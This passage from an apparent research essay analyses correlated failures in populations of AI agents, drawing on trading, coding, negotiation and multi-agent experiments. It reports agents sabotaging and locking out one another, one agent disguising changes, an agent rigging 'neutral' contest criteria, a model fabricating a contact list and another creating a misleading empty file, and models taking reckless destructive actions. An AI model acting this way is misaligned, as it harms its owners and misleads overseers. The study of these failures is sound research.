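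Their reply holds only if there is a fixed number of jobs and each person takes only one. They acknowledge that it fails for film awards, because every jury can give its prize to the same actor. Many failures of AI agents are more like awards than jobs. If one agent pays a forged invoice, the next agent can still pay it too.

### Getting the lost information back

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. In their simulations, firms hired from 1,000 candidates using estimates of each candidate's value. The errors in these estimates had half the standard deviation of the candidates' true values. Firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms that shared one estimate, but firms that shared the average of all the independent estimates did best.

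A shared algorithm can therefore recover the lost information if it combines information from the separate ones. With ten firms, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.16. If the models tended to make the same mistakes, with an error correlation of 0.5, averaging would reduce it only to 0.37.

A combined algorithm also needs someone to collect all the information it uses, which Hedden and Raghavan concede may not be practical. For example, one firm might give candidates a personality test while another looks at their social media, and the combined algorithm would need both for every candidate.

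Letting agents discuss a decision is not an adequate substitute. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. Each agent knew some facts that the others didn't, and the facts they all knew favoured the worse option. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly, but groups running on Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups on other models only 17 to 36%.

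Even a very good combined algorithm leaves everyone with the same remaining errors. This matters little in hiring, where firms mostly care about the average quality of the people they hire. It could matter a lot where simultaneous failures do extra damage, since the opening example required a fifty-fold improvement in reliability.

Sharing results can also stop a group from learning. Hedden and Raghavan simulated people choosing repeatedly between two options with unknown success rates, always picking the one that had done better so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone who sees those results may abandon it for good. Groups that don't share results are less likely to all make this mistake. If each of five groups independently had a 20% chance of abandoning the better option, all five would do so about three times in 10,000.

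Search engines and online platforms already show some uncertain options to find out how good they are. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, a combined algorithm revealed the best candidates about as well as separate algorithms did, and it led to better hires along the way. So this is more an argument against a shared algorithm that never experiments than against sharing itself.

### Mixing models

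Using models from different developers is a limited remedy. Ross and colleagues show why by dividing the variance of an agent's residual into three parts: one common to agents from the same model family, one common to all agents because they share information or circumstances, and one unique to each agent.

Suppose these parts make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the variance. In a large population running on one family, the floor is 70% of a single agent's variance, because only the unique part averages out. Dividing the population equally among ten families shrinks the first part to a tenth, which lowers the floor to 4% + 30% = 34%. More families would lower it further, but never below 30%.

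Mixing model families would probably help less than this, because the calculation assumes that their habits are independent. In the trading scenarios, models from different companies were not significantly less correlated than models from the same company, and benchmark tests have found only modest differences. A company has little reason to choose a weaker model for variety if others get most of the benefit.

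Shared circumstances may be easier to change. In the simulated market, much of the common behaviour arose because all the agents began with the same cash and holdings, so they reached their limits at similar times. Giving them different starting positions would address that without changing any model.

Reid and colleagues describe a case in which a shared input misled a mixed group of agents. In AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work together, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. When o3 asked for the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A label showing who had created the file, and from what evidence, might have helped more than adding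 a model from another company.

Training data can be a shared input too. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when several models trained on the same data can avoid failing together. Retraining on the same data can produce models that fail on different cases if the failures come from randomness in training, but it won't help if the data lack the relevant examples.

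Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model can judge correctly only if it was trained on an example from it. A random set of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group, in which case no model trained on the set can judge the group correctly. Training more models on the same set doesn't lower that chance, but increasing the set to about 4,600 applicants lowers it to 1%.

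### Keeping failures from spreading

Another approach is segmentation, or limiting the connections between agents so that a failure in one part of a system can't reach the rest. Suppose each compromised agent compromises 0.9 others on average. One initial failure then leads to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 compromised agents in total. If cutting some of the connections reduces that average to 0.5, the total falls to two. If the average is above 1, the failure can keep spreading until there are no agents left to compromise.

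Nagaraj and Lee point out that this can limit contagion but not a failure that starts everywhere at once. If a faulty update reaches every copy of a model, it doesn't matter whether the copies can communicate. They conclude that only preventing the fault or reducing dependence on the shared model lowers this part of the risk.

Agents may still be able to persuade one another after the technical connections between them are cut. Suppose each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.5 others through shared software and persuades another 0.7 to take harmful actions. The total is 1.2, which is more than 1, so the failure can spread even though neither route would sustain it alone.

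Reid and colleagues also recommend circuit breakers, which are hard limits on how fast an agent can act or how much it can spend. These work whatever caused the failure, and can reduce the damage each agent does when all of them fail together. It is hard to choose limits that are low enough to matter but don't interrupt ordinary work.

### Testing agents together

Judging these remedies requires knowing how often agents from different companies fail together. Ross and colleagues call for correlation audits across populations of agents, in addition to tests of individual models. An auditor could give many companies' agents the same cases and count how many fail on each. In the opening example, independent agents would almost never produce more than ten failures on one case, so one case with 40 failures would be strong evidence of a common weakness.

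An audit of ordinary activity alone could miss a fault that the agents share. If the fault appears on 1% of days, there is a 37% chance that 100 days of records won't include it. The audit would also need to test the agents under deliberately difficult conditions, such as a false report that reaches all of them.

Agreement between agents can't safely replace an audit. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a shared failure can look like successful checking, because every agent gives the same answer with high confidence. The paper suggests treating unanimous agreement on unfamiliar or ambiguous cases as a warning sign.

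Financial researchers already have suitable measures, including one that compares the share of traders buying an asset with the share expected if they acted independently. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied such market-wide measures to live trading by AI agents. The necessary records are also hard to get. Each company can see its own agents, but Reid and colleagues note that on the open internet it cannot verify which models other companies use.

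## How much does average capability matter by itself?

A company that moves all its agents to a better model raises their average capability without making them differ more. If the danger came mainly from differences between agents, the upgrade should not make them much safer. An experimenter can test this by replacing the model the agents run on while keeping the differences between them the same.

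### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic did this in its August 2026 experiments. It told three copies of the same Claude model to convert one Python program, each to a different language. The program ran on a machine the three agents shared, and at first none of them knew the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

With every model, the agents soon took one another's work for deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged one another and protected their own changes, sometimes in disguise. Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes: one agent locked the others out (force), all but one gave up (passivity), all three agreed on a way to resolve the conflict (truce), or the conflict was never settled.

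Episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. The instructions conflicted just as much each time, so the choice of model made a large difference.

But the conflict arose only because the agents had different instructions. Three agents converting the program to the same language would have had much less to disagree about, although Anthropic didn't test this. The experiment shows that the model strongly affects how a conflict ends, but conflicts may still start because of differences between agents.

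The 98% figure also doesn't show actions that agents later reversed. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. On a company's live server, the lockout could have done damage before it was reversed. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily coordinate better, and can take forceful action sooner.

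A truce also doesn't give every owner what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language made the program perform best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their instructions.

Because a truce needs everyone's consent, one hostile agent could prevent it. If the three agents decide independently, a truce rate of 98% means that each agrees about 99.3% of the time. Replacing one of them with an agent that agrees only 30% of the time would lower the truce rate to about 30%. Three identical agents with the same average willingness as this mixed group (76%) would reach a truce 44% of the time. Both the lower average and the wider spread therefore reduce the truce rate in this example, but Anthropic never mixed models, so we don't know how Mythos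 5 would behave alongside an older one.

### Sharing code and judging sources

Newer models also did better in Anthropic's other experiments, though not always by cooperating more. In one, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game, with every agent in a group running the same model. In the 80-agent groups, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they completed few of them. Their proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

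Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a fair amount of work on shared files. (The games were bad whichever model the agents used.)

Another test measured how well a single agent copes with a dishonest source. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the liar by comparing them. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

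Mythos 5 also had a large lead in the experiment where groups of four had to pool private facts. The agents in the weaker groups could weigh the evidence when they had all of it, but in groups they failed to mention the decisive facts or gave them too little weight after someone mentioned them.

### Capability or disposition?

A newer model can do better because it is more capable or because its developer has trained it to have a different disposition. Disposition here means what an agent tends to do when it could do several things, and it includes caution and policy.

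Either greater capability or greater willingness to stop could explain the truces. An agent needs some ability to work out that the others have conflicting instructions and to predict how they will react, and it also has to be willing to stop. Anthropic suspects that both matter.

Capability alone doesn't explain the results well. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a commentary on the experiments, points out that Sonnet 5 came second to Mythos 5 in truces, and that Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview don't rank in order of capability either. Sonnet models are smaller and cheaper than Opus or Mythos models.

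General good behaviour doesn't predict the truces either. According to the safety report for Mythos 5, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, the model behaves slightly worse than Mythos Preview, yet it reached more truces. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Disposition also keeps changing between releases. The later Opus 5 scored better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour.

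In the coding experiment, a weaker model could also follow a policy of keeping to its own files, but combining conflicting changes takes skill. Catching a liar also takes skill. However, Anthropic thinks all its models understand in the abstract that sources can have motives, and that the models fail to act on this unless prompted.

Anthropic could tell the two apart with a simple test: give an older model better instructions. It could tell Opus 4.6 agents that their colleagues may have conflicting orders and that they should ask a human if so. If truces became nearly as common as with Mythos 5, the older model already had the ability. The distinction will matter more if developers start training for cooperation directly, as Epoch AI expects in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, because models could then get much better at working together without becoming more capable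 in general.

Researchers disagree about whether capability makes groups of agents safer. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues judged that most of the risk to organisations at the time came from agents that weren't capable enough. Huang and colleagues argue that more capable agents can be better at exploiting others and can converge on wrong answers with more confidence. However, Huang and colleagues designed their experiments to isolate the effects of how agents interact, so the results are weak evidence about capability.

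### When a strong agent bargains with a weak one

Negotiation experiments show the effects of capability gaps more directly. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over real products, from electronics to houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost and the buyer had a budget. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models were the weak ones.

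Weak buyers paid 1 to 2% more, and weak sellers received 7 to 14% less, than in deals between two strong agents. The second figure is the fall in price, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost profit, so the percentage loss of profit is larger. If a product costs the seller $80 and would have sold for $100, a 14% price cut reduces the profit from $20 to $6.

The seller lost money mostly because it negotiated poorly, not because of the gap between the two agents, although the paper calls the negotiations an "imbalanced game". When GPT-3.5 was the seller, replacing the buyer with any of the other models changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. A buyer as weak as GPT-3.5 itself got nearly as good a deal as a strong one, so the seller would have lost money even without a gap.

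These models are very old now, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used newer ones and real goods. In December 2025, agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees in four parallel markets. In two markets, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. The people with Haiku agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, as they rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus agents.

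Anthropic didn't run a market with only Haiku agents. Going from an all-Opus market to a mixed one lowers average capability and widens the spread between agents, so we can't tell which change caused any difference in results. If everyone had used Haiku, nobody would have had a better model than anyone else, but there might have been fewer deals.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. It reports 9,840 negotiations between a seller agent, whose goods cost it $30 each, and a buyer agent that could resell them for $60 each. The agents had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, but only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low.

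When each model bargained with a copy of itself, capability mattered a good deal:

| Models | Share of the available profit they achieved | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest from each company | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Middle | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Weakest | 91.0% | 19.2% |

Capability didn't differ within these pairs, so a capability gap can't have caused the losses. Most of the loss-making deals came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, which don't reason step by step before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does, was also in the weakest group, but its rate of loss-making deals was only 2.9%.

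The stronger models also took longer to agree, so capability helps less when time is short. When Liang and Xu counted each round of delay as a cost, the three groups achieved 65.3%, 68.0% and 65.4% of the available profit, so the strongest models no longer had an advantage.

Liang and Xu then paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini:

| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's share of the profit | Seller's share |
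|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 64.8% |

In mixed pairs, GPT-5.2 took 59% of the profit and GPT-5-mini took 41%, averaged over the two roles. The gap in capability shifted profit from one side to the other but had little effect on the total. Mixed pairs achieved 96.8% of the available profit and uniform pairs 96.1%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Similarly, in the pricing experiments, pairing a large model with a smaller one barely changed the price.

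Differences in policy reduced profit more. Qwen3-Max, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are their companies' strongest models in the study, and each achieved at least 98% of the available profit when paired with a copy of itself. Mixed pairs achieved only 91.9% when Qwen3-Max sold to GPT-5.2 and 94.0% when it sold to Gemini 3 Pro. When Qwen3-Max was the buyer instead, the loss was less than 2%. So a mixed pair can do worse than two copies of either model even when neither model is weak, although here that depended on which model was selling.

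How hard an agent bargains also affects its share. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of negotiation tests, Doubao 2.0 Pro settled in about two rounds and did much worse for its side than Claude Opus 4.6, which took more than four. An owner's instructions can influence this. Liang and Xu told their agents how much to mind delay, which changed the buyer's share by about 40 percentage points. Swapping GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini changed it by about 17. But in Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

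### What a new model changes

Outside the laboratory, average capability rarely changes by itself. Suppose half of a large population of agents run on model A and half on model B, and both models solve 60% of a set of test tasks. A company then releases model C, which solves 80%, and the agents' owners gradually switch to it:

| Agents on model C | Average score | Standard deviation | Chance that two random agents run on the same model |
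|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 70 | 10 | 38% |
| 80% | 76 | 8 | 66% |
| All | 80 | 0 | 100% |

Average capability rises steadily, while the spread widens and then disappears. Model sharing falls, then rises above its original level. Errors could become more correlated even if owners switched to several new models instead of one, because more capable models made more similar errors in the trading experiments.

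Old versions of a model can stay in use for a long time. In Anthropic's coding tool, a user who selects "opus" moves to newer versions over time, while one who enters a model's full name stays on that version, according to *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a Japanese article on whether Opus 4.8 had got worse. Two companies that both say they use Opus may therefore be running different models.

If accidents fell after the release of model C, the cause might be the higher average or any of the other changes. Because the three columns change differently, good records from several releases could help to separate their effects. But the first companies to switch may be unusually careful, and companies tend to give better models harder tasks and less supervision. Comparisons between roads have a similar problem, because faster roads are often better built.

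### An experiment that would separate them

An experimenter can avoid these problems by choosing the groups. Suppose twelve agents share a server and each has jobs to complete, and the experimenter counts the episodes in which the server fails. Solo tests establish that some agents have low capability, some middle and some high. The table shows invented results for four groups:

| Group | Average score | Standard deviation | Episodes in which the server fails |
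|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve low | 60 | 0 | 30% |
| Twelve middle | 70 | 0 | 14% |
| Twelve high | 80 | 0 | 10% |
| Six low, six high | 70 | 10 | 26% |

Among the three uniform groups, the low and high groups differ by 20 percentage points, which is the effect of average capability. The mixed group has the same average as the middle group, so the 12-point difference between them is the effect of spread.

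The low and high groups also help to explain those 12 points. If each agent added to the risk according to its own capability alone, the mixed group's failure rate would be about halfway between theirs, at 20%. So 6 of the 12 points would arise even if the agents didn't interact, because low capability adds more risk than high capability removes. The other 6 would come from strong and weak agents interacting. Without the low and high groups, it would be impossible to separate these two effects. Better rules for sharing the server might remove the risk from interaction, but only improving or removing the weak agents would deal with the rest.

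To vary correlation as well, the experimenter runs each group in two versions. In one, all twelve agents receive the same report on the server's condition, and the report is wrong in 10% of episodes. In the other, each agent receives its own report, which is wrong just as often but on different occasions. Each agent's information is equally good in both versions, so the average and the spread stay the same. The experimenter should still measure how often the agents err together, because the errors of a strong and a weak agent can't be perfectly correlated if one errs more often.

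The hardest part of the experiment is changing capability without changing disposition. Using different models changes both. Giving one model more time to reason might avoid this, but in Liang and Xu's study, more reasoning made GPT-5.2 settle faster without changing the total profit or how the agents divided it. The experimenter would therefore have to confirm in solo tests that capability differs between reasoning levels. Caution and speed are easier to set, with a threshold for acting and a fixed delay. The experiment should be repeated with each, since the original worry is also about differences in those traits.

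A study would need about 170 episodes per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 14% and 26%. To detect the difference between 26% and the halfway point of 20%, it would need nearly 600 per group, or about 4,700 for all eight combinations. Liang and Xu ran more than twice that many negotiations, so this is feasible for short tasks, but it would be expensive with four-hour episodes like Anthropic's.

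Several studies already contain parts of this design:

| Study | What it varied | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu | Capability in uniform and mixed pairs | A middle group matched to the mixed pairs, larger groups, control of correlation |
| Anthropic, conflicting instructions | The model, with the conflict between instructions fixed | Mixed groups, separation of capability from disposition |
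| Anthropic, Project Deal | All strong agents or a mixture | Markets with only weak or only middling agents |
| Chong and colleagues | The number of strong agents among eleven | Strong agents that aren't copies of one model, enough runs |
| Ezaki and colleagues | Correlation, with average behaviour nearly fixed | Lasting differences between agents |

Liang and Xu's study would probably be the easiest to extend. They could find a model whose solo results lie halfway between those of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, pair it with itself, and compare the total profit with that of the mixed pairs. Replacing GPT-5-mini with a weaker model would make a better test, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini both almost always avoid loss-making deals.
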